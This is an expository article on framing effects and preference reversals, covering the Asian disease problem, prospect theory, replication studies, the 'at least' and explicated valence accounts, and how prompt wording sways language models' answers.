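# Framing effects, preference reversals and language models' sensitivity to prompt wording

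## What it means for an attitude to survive a change of wording

A framing effect is a systematic change in judgment or choice when one description is replaced by another that is meant to be equivalent. Psychologists have documented such effects in people for more than four decades, and researchers now find that language models' answers also shift with the wording of a question. For example, ground beef that is 80% lean is also 20% fat, and Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, asks whether a shopper would pay the same price under either label.

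In *How Consumers Are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (Levin and Gaeth, 1988), consumers rated several qualities of ground beef more favourably when it was labelled "75% lean" than when it was labelled "25% fat". The difference shrank when they tasted the meat. Levin and Gaeth explain this with an averaging model, in which tasting the beef provides enough information to dilute the label's effect.

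Suppose a shopper rates the beef 7 out of 10 under one label and would have rated it 5 under the other. The shopper may have had a settled opinion all along, and the label distorted how they reported it. Or they may have had no opinion until they were asked, and then formed one partly from the label. The tasting result fits the second reading somewhat better, since the label had the most influence when consumers had little other information, but it doesn't rule out the first.

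### Attitudes and their objects

An attitude is a mental state directed at something, such as a belief, a preference or a valuation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), to believe something is roughly to take it to be the case. Most contemporary philosophers treat belief as a stance towards a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. On this view, a change of wording that keeps the proposition the same should keep the belief the same too.

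Philosophers disagree about what it is to have a belief. Representationalists think it is to have a stored representation that one can retrieve when it is relevant. Dispositionalists think it is a pattern in what a person does and would do. Someone who believes that it is raining will tend to agree when asked, to be surprised by a dry pavement, and to take an umbrella if they want to stay dry. Neither camp equates a belief with one answer to one question, but they interpret unstable answers differently. A representationalist can treat the instability as a fault in retrieval that leaves the stored belief intact. For a dispositionalist, the answers are part of the belief, so enough instability means there is less of a belief.

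A preference is a comparison in which an agent ranks X above Y. Economists often take X and Y to be bundles of goods, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants a fire or a shelter, so she is ranking the results she can get from the goods. Most philosophers therefore take the objects of preference to be propositions as well. A valuation, by contrast, puts a figure on a single thing, such as the lowest price at which someone would sell a lottery ticket.

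Lottery tickets bring in uncertainty, and with it two sums. The expected value of a gamble is the total of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so a half chance of 20,000 ducats has an expected value of 10,000. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for that ticket and a pauper could not, because an extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. Expected utility allows for this. It replaces the money with a utility, a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers each outcome:

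EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

Here A is an act, o runs over its possible outcomes, P is probability and U is utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a long walk with a 60% chance of rain. Suppose getting wet has utility 0, staying dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Expected utility theory recommends the act with the higher expected utility, which is taking the umbrella. The calculation uses outcomes and probabilities, and has no term for the wording of the weather forecast.

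### Description invariance and procedure invariance

Description invariance requires that a judgment or choice stay the same under equivalent descriptions of the options. Let d and d′ be two descriptions of one option, and e and e′ two descriptions of another. An agent who prefers the first option when reading d and e must also prefer it when reading d′ and e′. The economist Arrow (1981), in *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, calls this property extensionality and illustrates it with a shopper's budget. If all prices and the shopper's income double, the figures describing the budget change but the shopper can still afford the same goods. Economists take it as an axiom that the shopper will then make the same purchases.

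Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, leave it to the decision maker to judge whether two descriptions are equivalent. If she would, on reflection, regard them as describing the same problem, they should lead to the same choice, even if she never reflects. This makes the requirement harder to dismiss, because a person who violates it contradicts her own view of the problem, not just a theorist's.

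Procedure invariance similarly requires that equivalent ways of asking for a preference, such as choosing and pricing, give the same ranking. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (2006) explain in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* that, under this requirement, anyone who prefers A to B should also set a higher minimum selling price on A.

*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes a 1988 experiment that shows how the requirement can fail even when no gambles are involved. The experiment concerned two programmes for a polluted beach, a complete clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. Of 104 people asked to choose between them, 48% chose the complete clean-up. Another 170 people did a matching task, in which they saw one programme in full and the other with a figure missing, and filled in the figure that would make the two equally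 good. Each answer implies a ranking. For example, someone who considers the partial clean-up at $400,000 as good as the complete one must prefer it at its actual price of $250,000. By this method, only 12% preferred the complete clean-up.

Decision theory builds both invariances into its account of preferences. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. A function stays the same however it is written down, so two descriptions of one act cannot have different utilities. Tversky and Kahneman remark that for this reason theorists rarely list invariance as an axiom; it is already implied by how they characterise the options. Similarly, the theory starts from a single ranking of the options, which can be measured through either choices or prices.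 When the two measurements disagree, it is unclear which ranking the theory describes.

Theorists have given up other parts of expected utility theory more readily than invariance. Some dropped the rule that states in which both options yield the same outcome should not affect the choice. Others dropped transitivity, the rule that whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. They kept invariance, perhaps because violating it can cost people money by their own reckoning, as one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems shows. They asked 150 people to make two decisions together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most popular combination, chosen by 73%, was the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760.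 The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. Only 3% chose that combination, but people invariably choose it when they see the totals.

An agent could satisfy the requirement in two ways. One is to translate every description into a standard form before evaluating it, for instance by always converting "fat" into "lean". Tversky and Kahneman compare this with vision, where a white circle seen from a sharp angle in dim light still looks white and round. The other is to choose strictly by expected value, which is the same under any wording. People don't spontaneously do either when they choose.

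### How a language model produces an answer

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The model's input, called the prompt, is all the text it has to work from when it answers. This includes the user's question, any earlier turns of the conversation and often instructions from the company running the service, which the user does not see. The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

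Ordinary use does not alter the trained model, so a new session starts with no memory of earlier ones unless the service inserts saved notes into the prompt. Researchers can therefore ask about "80% lean" in one session and "20% fat" in another without the first answer influencing the second, which they cannot do with a person.

The software usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, it will answer A in about 60 runs out of 100 at temperature 1, about 69 at temperature 0.5, and about 55 at temperature 2. By convention, temperature 0 means always taking the most probable token.

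A model can therefore give different answers to exactly the same prompt. To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher has to run each version many times and compare the shares of each answer. Temperature 0 removes most of this noise but can exaggerate small differences. If a new wording moves the probability of A from 51% to 49%, every answer flips. People's choices also vary. Cailloux and Destercke quote Tversky's 1969 observation that people who face the same pair of options repeatedly often switch between them, with no sign that their tastes have changed. They distinguish this fluctuation from shifts that depend predictably on presentation, and consider it a weaker challenge to the idea of a complete set of preferences.

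Conversational models answer directly, while reasoning models first generate text that works through the problem at length, and their final answer depends partly on that text. Many current systems can operate in either mode. The difference could well affect framing effects, because a reasoning model can write out that 20% fat means 80% lean before answering, though it won't necessarily do so. People tend to skip this translation into a standard form.

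### From changing answers to missing attitudes

Prompt sensitivity, a change in a language model's answers caused by a change in the prompt that should not matter, is a common problem in measuring what models prefer. *Style over Story* (2025), a study of models' preferences among 200 narrative constraints, tries to limit it by shuffling the constraints between runs and using several versions of the instructions. Researchers can also vary the method of asking. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compares the values that models appear to favour in short and long answers, which is close to a test of procedure invariance. How well the two sets of values agreed depended on the number of arguments in the long answer.

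Some people go further and conclude from such results that the model has no real belief or preference, because its answer changes with the wording.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) applies this reasoning to models' statements about their own consciousness. After the model was trained to follow instructions, the rate at which it denied being conscious varied by 89.6 percentage points across five framings. The paper argues that if the denials expressed a stable view, their rate would be the same under the two framings that pose the same question, one plain and one negated. Those rates differed by 33.2 points. This smaller difference is the relevant one because the other three framings also change the model's task. But even this comparison is imperfect, because the negated prompt, which drew denials 92% of the time, stated that the model has no inner life and so supplied an answer along with the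 question. Whether a change of wording "should not matter" is itself a judgment, and much of the conclusion depends on it.

People's answers change with the wording too. In the best-known example, the Asian disease problem, most people choose a sure option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, but a gamble when they are described as deaths. McNeil and colleagues found a similar shift among doctors in a study of lung cancer treatments. Some respondents read that of 100 people having surgery, 90 live through the treatment and 34 are alive after five years, while of 100 having radiation, all live through the treatment and 22 are alive after five years. Others read the same statistics as deaths, with each figure subtracted from 100. Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% of the first group and 44% of the second chose radiation. Arrow reports that support for surgery among the physicians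 fell from 84% to 50% when the statistics were given as deaths.

Researchers have not agreed on what results like these imply about respondents. Slovic argues in *The construction of preference* that people often construct their preferences while answering, rather than simply revealing ones they already had. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that no single theory can both describe how people choose and prescribe how they should, but they still refer to respondents' preferences.

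## The Asian disease problem and how well it replicates

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia a short questionnaire in class. It asked them to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. The programmes' outcomes were described as lives saved to 152 students and as deaths to another 155.

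| | Version about lives saved | Version about deaths | What happens to the 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure option | 200 people saved (72% chose this) | 400 people dead (22% chose this) | 200 live, 400 die |
| Gamble | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody (28%) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die (78%) | 1/3 chance that all live, 2/3 chance that all die |

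The last column holds for both versions if "200 saved" means exactly 200, which some researchers dispute. Both options save 200 people on average, since the gamble has a one-third chance of saving all 600. Even so, under expected utility theory, a cautious planner can prefer the sure option and a bolder one can prefer the gamble, but neither should switch when the wording changes.

The framing gap is the share of people choosing the sure option under the gain wording minus the share choosing it under the loss wording. Here it is 72 − 22 = 50 percentage points. With groups of this size the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Tversky and Kahneman also report the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, but give no figures.

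Nobody could run this experiment with real lives, but Tversky and Kahneman had some evidence that people don't make such choices merely out of carelessness with imaginary stakes. In their pair of money decisions, most people chose a sure gain and a risky loss, which together made the worse combination. When they cut the stakes to a fiftieth and let one respondent in ten play for real money, 60% still chose the worse combination, compared with 73% when the money was imaginary.

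### Deriving the switch from prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman explain the result with prospect theory, their description, published two years earlier, of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people evaluate outcomes as changes from a reference point, a state of affairs they treat as neutral. For instance, someone who has lost $140 at the races may take the money they have now as their reference point and see a last $10 bet as a chance to win $140 or lose $10. If their reference point is still the money they had that morning, the same bet is a chance to break even.

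The wording of the disease problem can move the reference point in a similar way. Readers of "200 people will be saved" tend to compare this with everyone dying, so they see the 200 as a gain, while readers of "400 people will die" tend to compare it with nobody dying and see the 400 as a loss. Kühberger points out that neither version offers a real gain, because the disease can only take lives.

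The theory then gives each gain or loss a value, which grows more slowly than the number itself. The step from a gain of $10 to one of $20 feels bigger than the step from $110 to $120, and the same is true of losses. Losses also count for more than gains of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman put numbers on this in 1992, using gambles over money. Their median estimates give:

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

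v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

It is a stretch to use these figures for lives, but they show how the explanation works. Taking the probabilities at face value, the version about lives saved comes out as follows:

- Sure option: 200^0.88 ≈ 106
- Gamble: 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 1/3 × 278 ≈ 93

And the version about deaths:

- Sure option: −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −2.25 × 195 ≈ −439
- Gamble: 2/3 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) ≈ 2/3 × (−627) ≈ −418

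On the curve, the sure option has the higher value in the first version and the gamble has the higher value in the second, which matches what most of the students chose. Saving 600 people is worth only about 2.6 times as much as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth less than saving 200 for certain. Similarly, 600 deaths are only about 1.4 times as bad as 400, so a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths is less bad than 400 certain deaths.

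The factor of 2.25 doesn't affect this prediction. It multiplies both options in the version about deaths, so it cannot change which has the higher value. Without it, the figures would be −195 and −186, and the gamble would still be higher. Kühberger cites a factor of 1.955 from a meta-analysis of more than 600 estimates, and this leads to the same prediction. The derivation therefore doesn't need loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, although people often connect it with the disease problem.

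Loss aversion does matter when a label decides whether the same difference counts as a gain or a loss. Tversky and Kahneman borrow an example from the economist Richard Thaler, in which the credit-card industry wanted shops to call the difference between cash and card prices a cash discount, not a card surcharge. By the formulas above, a $5 discount is worth about 4 and a $5 surcharge about −9, so customers should mind paying the surcharge much more than missing the discount.

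The full theory also replaces each probability with a decision weight. People give moderate and high probabilities less weight than they should, which makes the gamble less attractive as a gain and less frightening as a loss. If a 2/3 chance gets a weight of only 0.6, the value of the gamble in the version about deaths rises from −418 to −376, and the predicted switch becomes stronger.

Low probabilities fit the theory less well. Because people give them too much weight, the 1992 version of prospect theory predicts that the usual pattern will reverse, with people taking risks for gains and avoiding them for losses. Kühberger and colleagues looked for this reversal in a 1999 meta-analysis and did not find it. *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect* instead describes an inverted U, with a smaller effect at extreme probabilities such as 1% and 99% than at moderate ones.

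When Kühberger and Gradl had people rate the options one at a time, the wording changed the ratings of the sure option but had little effect on the ratings of the gamble. By the calculation above, both should change, since the gamble goes from 93 to −418. Perhaps people mostly react to a sure option that sounds good in one version and bad in the other. Fuzzy-trace theory, a rival account based on the bare meaning people take from the options, doesn't need the curve either. Prospect theory correctly predicts the direction of the original result, but that is weak evidence that people do anything like its calculation.

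### Kinds of framing

Researchers use the word "framing" for several different kinds of experiment, and only some of them test description invariance. In emphasis framing, each description draws attention to a different aspect of an issue. For example, a speaker can present government aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a public expense. These descriptions aren't meant to be equivalent, and a listener who responds to them differently may have different considerations in mind. Kühberger cites a count of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007, of which about 60% studied emphasis framing and only about 20% used descriptions meant to be equivalent, as a test of invariance requires.

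The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, where people choose between options that differ in risk and the wording presents the outcomes as gains or losses. Attribute framing changes how one quality of one thing is described, as when the same beef is labeled 75% lean or 25% fat. In both kinds of framing, the alternative wordings are supposed to be equivalent. But prospect theory's account of risk does not explain why the beef label matters, because the beef example involves no gamble. A common explanation is that a positive word brings other positive things to mind.

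Goal framing concerns messages that recommend a behaviour. A leaflet might say that cancer screening improves readers' chance of early treatment, or that skipping it reduces that chance. Kühberger counts this as equivalence framing too, although the messages are less strictly equivalent here, because one describes what happens if the reader acts and the other what happens if she doesn't.

Goal framing has the weakest record. Meta-analyses by O'Keefe and Jensen found effects of around d = 0.10, meaning a difference between groups of about a tenth of a standard deviation. In another meta-analysis of 24 randomised trials of messages about cancer, messages emphasising losses somewhat increased detection behaviour in the short run, but wording did not change people's attitudes or intentions.

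The evidence on attribute framing is mostly positive but patchy. Kühberger knew of no meta-analysis covering the whole field. A meta-analysis of 76 effects from 25 food studies found that positive wording raised people's responses by d = 0.47 overall. The effect was large for how people evaluated the food (0.82) but close to zero for what they intended to do about it (0.05). A shopper may well rate "lean" beef higher without being any more likely to buy it.

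Framing also affects moral judgments. McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, in which the wording stressed either the good or the bad side of an outcome. The effect was d = 0.50 in between-subjects designs, where each participant sees only one version. McDonald also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results over null ones, so the true effect is probably smaller.

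### Replications of the disease problem

An early meta-analysis of framing (Kühberger, 1998) covered more than 200 effects from about 30,000 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.31. That average is on the low side, possibly because it pools many different tasks. The 1999 meta-analysis included more than 40 studies that resembled the original problem, and in those studies 63% of people chose the sure gain while 41% chose the sure loss.

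Steiger and Kühberger repeated and extended the 1998 work twenty years later, correcting for publication bias. Their estimate, d = 0.52, was higher than the old one, although such a correction normally lowers an estimate. Kühberger takes this to mean that framing research has no publication bias. That conclusion seems premature, since the rise could also come from the way they extended the analysis. The effect ranged from 0.16 to 0.91 depending on the task and the design.

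A better safeguard is to publish every result. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) did this in the Many Labs project, reported in *Investigating variation in replicability*, which tested 13 effects on 36 samples with 6,344 people in all. They changed the disease problem only by dropping the word "Asian" and replacing the United States with the participants' own country. FORRT, an open-science group, gives the result as d = 0.60 on its replication page for *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. The original effect was about d = 1.2, so it replicated clearly, at about half the size. It also varied little between samples, unlike some of the larger effects in the project.

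The COVID-19 pandemic then made the scenario less hypothetical. COVIDiSTRESS, an online survey that about 150 researchers ran between March and May 2020, included the disease problem. Im and Chen analysed responses from more than 100,000 people in 49 countries and found an effect of h = 0.612 (h is another measure of the difference between two proportions, similar in size to d). *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) reported d = 0.69 among 88,181 people in 47 countries. Both papers use data from the same survey, so they count as one replication.

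Rachev and colleagues had predicted a larger effect than in Many Labs, because anxious people should be more sensitive to cues such as wording. They found one, and respondents who reported more stress or more worry about the virus showed a slightly larger effect. However, it would be wrong to attribute the whole increase to the pandemic, because the survey recruited people through social media, nearly three quarters of them were women, and among men the effect was no larger than in Many Labs. Earlier experiments on emotion also had conflicting results, with a good mood removing the framing effect in some and increasing it in others.

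The size of the effect differed substantially between countries. The Many Labs project could not easily detect such differences because more than 70% of its participants were American. Rachev and colleagues also found no relation between the framing effect and how closely people said they followed safety guidelines. This fits the poor record of goal framing and suggests that the disease problem is a weak guide to how public health messages work.

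Most replications keep the original numbers. In *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies* (2022), DeKay and colleagues instead ran metastudies, which consist of many tiny experiments, each with a different combination of features. They varied what was at stake (human lives, animals, money or crops), how much of it, the probability, the order of the options and several other things. Across three metastudies with 2,338 people, the effect held up under most of these changes, and Kühberger gives the average gap as about 26 percentage points. Replacing the sure option with a slightly risky one made the effect up to twice as large, whereas prospect theory predicts a smaller effect and fuzzy-trace theory predicts no difference.

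In a more recent study, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) recruited 1,697 American adults, who were better educated than the general population but resembled it in most other respects. Each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Participants who saw the standard wording chose the sure option 76.2% of the time in the gain version and 52.5% in the loss version. These percentages are less precise than the size of the study suggests, because DeKay was mainly interested in other descriptions and only 118 people saw the standard wording.

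Converting d to percentages makes these results easier to compare. Multiplying d by π/√3, or about 1.81, gives the logarithm of the odds ratio between the two groups. If one group is as far above 50% as the other is below it, a d of 0.60 means that 63% choose the sure option in one version and 37% in the other. The table uses this conversion for studies that report only d, and the corresponding conversion for those that report only h.

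| Evidence | Reported result | Framing gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, 1981 | 72% against 22% | 50 |
| Meta-analysis of many framing tasks, 1998 | d = 0.31 | about 14 |
| Meta-analysis of similar problems, 1999 | 63% against 41% | 22 |
| Meta-analysis corrected for publication bias, 2018 | d = 0.52 | about 23 |
| Many Labs, 2014 | d = 0.60 | about 27 |
| COVIDiSTRESS survey, 2020 | h = 0.612; d = 0.69 | about 30 |
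| Metastudy, 2022 | average gap | about 26 |
| DeKay, 2026 | 76.2% against 52.5% | 24 |

The estimates range from 22 to 30 points, excluding the original and the broad 1998 average. They agree well given how much the studies' methods differ, so about 25 points is a better benchmark than the original 50.

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) does not belong in the table, although FORRT lists it among four successful replications of the 1981 paper, because it tested that paper's Problem 10, about shopping. Tversky and Kahneman had asked people who were about to buy a jacket and a calculator whether they would travel 20 minutes to save $5 on the calculator. When the calculator cost $15, 68% said yes, but when it cost $125 and the jacket was the cheap item, only 29% did. In the replication, with 7,228 people and different goods, the figures were 49% and 32%. Like the disease effect,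 this effect is real but shrank by more than half. The saving and the total bill are the same in both versions, but the individual prices differ, so the shopping problem does not test rewording in the way the disease problem does.

Another of FORRT's four entries is about people valuing information more when they own it. Besides Many Labs, that leaves a 2021 study by Otterbring and colleagues, who found the framing effect with both a real disease and a hypothetical one.

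### A gap between groups and a majority that flips

In the original experiment, most people chose the sure option in one version and most chose the gamble in the other. Framing can also affect choices without reversing the majority. Kühberger gives a hypothetical example with 30 people in each group, in which 10 choose the sure gain and 3 choose the sure loss. The difference is statistically significant, but most people gamble in both versions. Among DeKay's participants, most choices went to the sure option under both wordings.

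Whether the majority flips depends on people's underlying taste for risk as well as on the wording. The share choosing the sure option differed between the two versions by 22 points in the 1999 meta-analysis and 24 points in DeKay's experiment. But the average share across the versions was 52% in the meta-analysis and 64% in the experiment, so the majority flipped in the meta-analysis and preferred the sure option in both versions of the experiment. A study can therefore replicate the framing effect even if the majority doesn't flip.

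The distinction matters less for description invariance, since any reliable gap between comparable groups counts against it. Prospect theory, at least in the simple form above, makes the stronger prediction that people will prefer the sure gain and the risky loss. Read strictly, it predicts that everyone will. Kühberger complains that the theory has no error model, which would specify how much people's choices should scatter around the prediction, so it is hard to say what percentage would refute it.

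The gap can be robust even if the wording doesn't change most people's choices. If 26 of every 100 people switched with the wording and the other 74 didn't, the gap would be 26 points. The number who switch could be higher if some go in the unexpected direction and cancel others out. Kühberger writes that about 75% of the original participants showed the effect, but the data can't establish this because each person saw only one version. The 72% who chose the sure gain include anyone who would have chosen the sure option under either wording.

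Several things could explain why the wording doesn't change someone's choice. A person who finds a two-in-three chance of losing everyone unacceptable will take the sure option in both versions. In the calculation above, the sure gain scores only 14% better than the gamble and the sure loss only 5% worse, so another consideration could easily outweigh the difference. Tversky and Kahneman say that the S-shaped value function does not fit everyone. For someone whose exponent was 1 instead of 0.88, the two options would tie under either wording, and the choice would depend on something else. Some people also know the problem already. In the COVIDiSTRESS survey, the 6,946 respondents who said they recognised it showed a smaller effect than those who didn't.

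Psychologists have found it difficult to predict who will be affected. Questionnaires about thinking style give inconsistent results, and skill with numbers makes little difference. Many psychologists had expected intuitive thinkers to be more susceptible than deliberate ones, since time pressure tends to increase the effect and forcing people to deliberate tends to reduce it. The results may be inconsistent partly because researchers measure different things. *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm* distinguishes between counting a participant's inconsistent choices and comparing how often they gamble under each wording. In 2023, Huizenga and colleagues tested four formal models of the framing effect against each other and found that a hybrid of several models fitted most people's choices better than any single one.

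## Whether the two descriptions say the same thing

A framing gap of 25 points violates description invariance only if "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" describe the same outcome. They seem to when 600 people are at risk, but some psychologists think readers learn different things from the two sentences. If so, some or all of the gap could be a sensible response.

### Reading "200" as "at least 200"

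People often use a number to state a minimum. A bank that asks for two forms of identification won't turn away a customer who brings three. The psychologist David Mandel suggested in a 2014 paper that people read the disease problem this way. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, the sure option might save more. If "400 people will die" means at least 400, the sure option can save no more than 200. Someone who reads the numbers this way has a good reason to like the sure option more in the first version.

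Mandel tested the idea in three experiments, as Fisher describes in *Rationalising Framing Effects* (2020). In one, participants read about 600 people stranded in a war-torn region. With no word added before the numbers, 58% chose the sure gain and 26% chose the sure loss, a gap of 32 points. When Mandel added "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, and the gap of 16 points was not statistically significant. In another, he asked participants after they had chosen whether they had taken the number to mean "at most", "exactly" or "at least". Only those who answered "at least" showed a framing effect, but some of them may have settled on that reading afterwards to justify their choice.

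In the test with "exactly", only about 38 people saw each version, so the margin of error on the 16-point gap is about 22 points either way. The data are therefore consistent with "exactly" removing the effect or leaving it unchanged.

Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the experiment with about 98 people per version and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly" in the text (*Exactly*, Data Colada blog, 2013). Their co-blogger Uri Simonsohn had been using "exactly" in a yearly classroom demonstration. Over two years, with 250 students, 63% chose the sure gain and 25% chose the sure loss. Chick, Reyna and Corbin also found a framing effect with Mandel's materials, even after adding instructions meant to make people read the numbers as exact.

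Mandel welcomed the replication but disputed what it showed. According to Fisher, he pointed out that the two sets of results do not differ significantly, although only one shows a significant framing effect. The point is fair, but it mostly shows how little the smaller study could establish. Mandel was also puzzled that Simmons and Nelson's participants responded in much the same way to "exactly" and "at least". They may not have been reading carefully, but if people choose the same way whether the number is exact or a minimum, that counts against his hypothesis too.

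Context can change how people read the numbers. When Jou, Shanteau and Harris gave people a version of the problem in which the only cure came from a scarce substance, with enough for 200 people, the framing effect disappeared. Mandel asked people how they understood this version, and they tended to say that at most 200 would be saved and at least 400 would die. On those readings the sure option is equally unappealing under both wordings, so the wording gives people no reason to choose differently.

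The hypothesis is harder to extend to money. Choices between monetary gambles also show framing effects, but McKenzie, Sher and colleagues doubt in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (2025) that people read the stated amount of a sure gain or loss as a minimum.

People may also not be right to read the numbers as minimums. Fisher notes that the disease problem tells participants to assume the figures are exact scientific estimates, which favours the exact reading. But estimates can be wrong, and the sure option doesn't mention what happens to everyone else. If the exact reading is correct, the framing effect is still a mistake under Mandel's hypothesis, but people make it when they interpret the numbers rather than when they choose.

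### Options that leave half the outcome out

In the standard problem, both possible results of the gamble are given, but the sure option is described only by the 200 who live or only by the 400 who die. Readers can work out the missing number by subtraction, but they may not. If they don't, they are comparing good news with mixed news in the first version, and bad news with mixed news in the second.

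In 2001, Druckman described the sure option as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and the framing effect disappeared. Kühberger points out that this sentence both gives the second number and mixes "saved" with "die", so it is unclear which change removed the effect. Several other experiments, including one by Kühberger in 1995, gave both numbers without mixing the two words, for example "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". They usually found no framing effect either, but their samples were small.

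Tombu and Mandel developed this observation into a theory, the explicated valence account. An option's "explicated valence" is whether its description explicitly mentions something good, something bad or both. In their account, people prefer a purely good description to a mixed one, and a mixed one to a purely bad one. They therefore choose the sure option over the mixed gamble when the sure option mentions only survivors, and the gamble when the sure option mentions only deaths. Unlike prospect theory, the account doesn't need a reference point or a curved value function.

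DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, put numbers on the account. A description scores +1 if it mentions only the good side, −1 if it mentions only the bad side, and 0 if it mentions both. Subtracting the sure option's score from the gamble's shows how strongly people should lean towards the gamble:

- Standard gain wording: 0 − 1 = −1, so people should prefer the sure option.
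- Standard loss wording: 0 − (−1) = +1, so people should prefer the gamble.
- Complete descriptions under either wording: 0 − 0 = 0, so there should be no framing effect.

There are three ways to describe each option, which gives nine possible pairs under each wording and 81 ways to match a gain pair with a loss pair. DeKay and Dou tested all 81 on 906 people online and 521 students. Depending on the match, the framing effect grew, shrank or reversed, largely as the scores predict. But people leaned somewhat more towards the gamble under the loss wording than the scores could explain, even when both descriptions were complete. However, only 97 people saw the complete descriptions, and the sure option always came first, which can enlarge the effect.

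DeKay therefore repeated the experiment in his 2026 study. He put the options in random order and showed complete descriptions to 477 of the 1,697 participants. The table gives the share of choices that went to the sure option in five of the comparisons, which are illustrated with the numbers from the disease problem.

| What the options mention | Gain wording | Loss wording | Framing gap (points) |
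|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: "200 saved" or "400 die"; complete gamble | 76.2% | 52.5% | 24 |
| Both options complete | 75.0% | 65.1% | 10 |
| "400 not saved" or "200 do not die"; complete gamble | 64.8% | 74.5% | −10 |
| Sure option's good side and gamble's bad side under gain wording, the opposite under loss wording | 88.7% | 17.7% | 71 |
| Sure option's bad side and gamble's good side under gain wording, the opposite under loss wording | 38.0% | 79.3% | −41 |

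The third row is especially hard to explain with prospect theory. "Saved" should still suggest gains and "die" should still suggest losses, but the effect is reversed, and the theory has no rule for a phrase such as "400 people will not be saved".

The account fails in the second row, where it predicts no gap. In that row, the gain version said how many people would and would not be saved, and the loss version said how many would and would not die. The gap was less than half the standard one, but it was statistically reliable and appeared whichever option came first, so giving both numbers was not enough to remove the effect in this sample. That makes it more likely that Druckman's use of both "saved" and "die" mattered, although nobody has compared the two methods in a sample of this size. DeKay suggests that earlier studies may have missed the effect by chance, or because their participants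 and scenarios differed.

DeKay also found a version of the account that predicts the remaining gap. "No people will be saved" arguably sounds worse than "400 people will not be saved", so the two shouldn't both score −1. Fitting the scores to people's choices gave "400 people will not be saved" a score of only −0.23, and "200 people will not die" a score of +0.23. A complete description scores the average of its two halves, so the complete sure option scores (1 − 0.23)/2, or about 0.39, under the gain wording and −0.39 under the loss wording, while the complete gamble stays at 0. This predicts a framing effect 39% as large as the standard one, and the observed gap was 42% as large in percentage points. The close match is less impressive because DeKay came up with this version after the experiment had been designed. But it also outperformed the other versions of explicated valence and of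 fuzzy-trace theory on the two samples from 2024.

Mandel's "at least" hypothesis can be scored in the same way, and in its simplest form it makes the same predictions as the original scores. "At least 200 saved" makes the sure option better and "at least 400 die" makes it worse, while a complete description rules out the "at least" reading. Much of the table therefore fits either theory, but the hypothesis doesn't explain the 10 points that remain when the descriptions are complete.

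### What a speaker's choice of words gives away

A listener can learn different things from two complete and exact descriptions of the same thing, because the speaker chose which one to use. Suppose a four-ounce measuring cup contains two ounces of water. "Half full" and "half empty" are both true, but McKenzie and Nelson found in 2003 that speakers are more likely to say "half empty" if the cup was full beforehand. Listeners, in turn, are more likely to infer that a cup was once full when they hear it called "half empty".

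Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006). To test it without asking people what they inferred, they gave each participant one full cup and one empty cup. The participant had to pour water from one into the other and then put "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" at the edge of the table. Both cups now held the same amount, so either cup fit the request. They report that people asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had been full than people asked for a half-full cup. The same happened with "1/4 empty" rather than "3/4 full", and with "3/4 empty" rather than "1/4 full".

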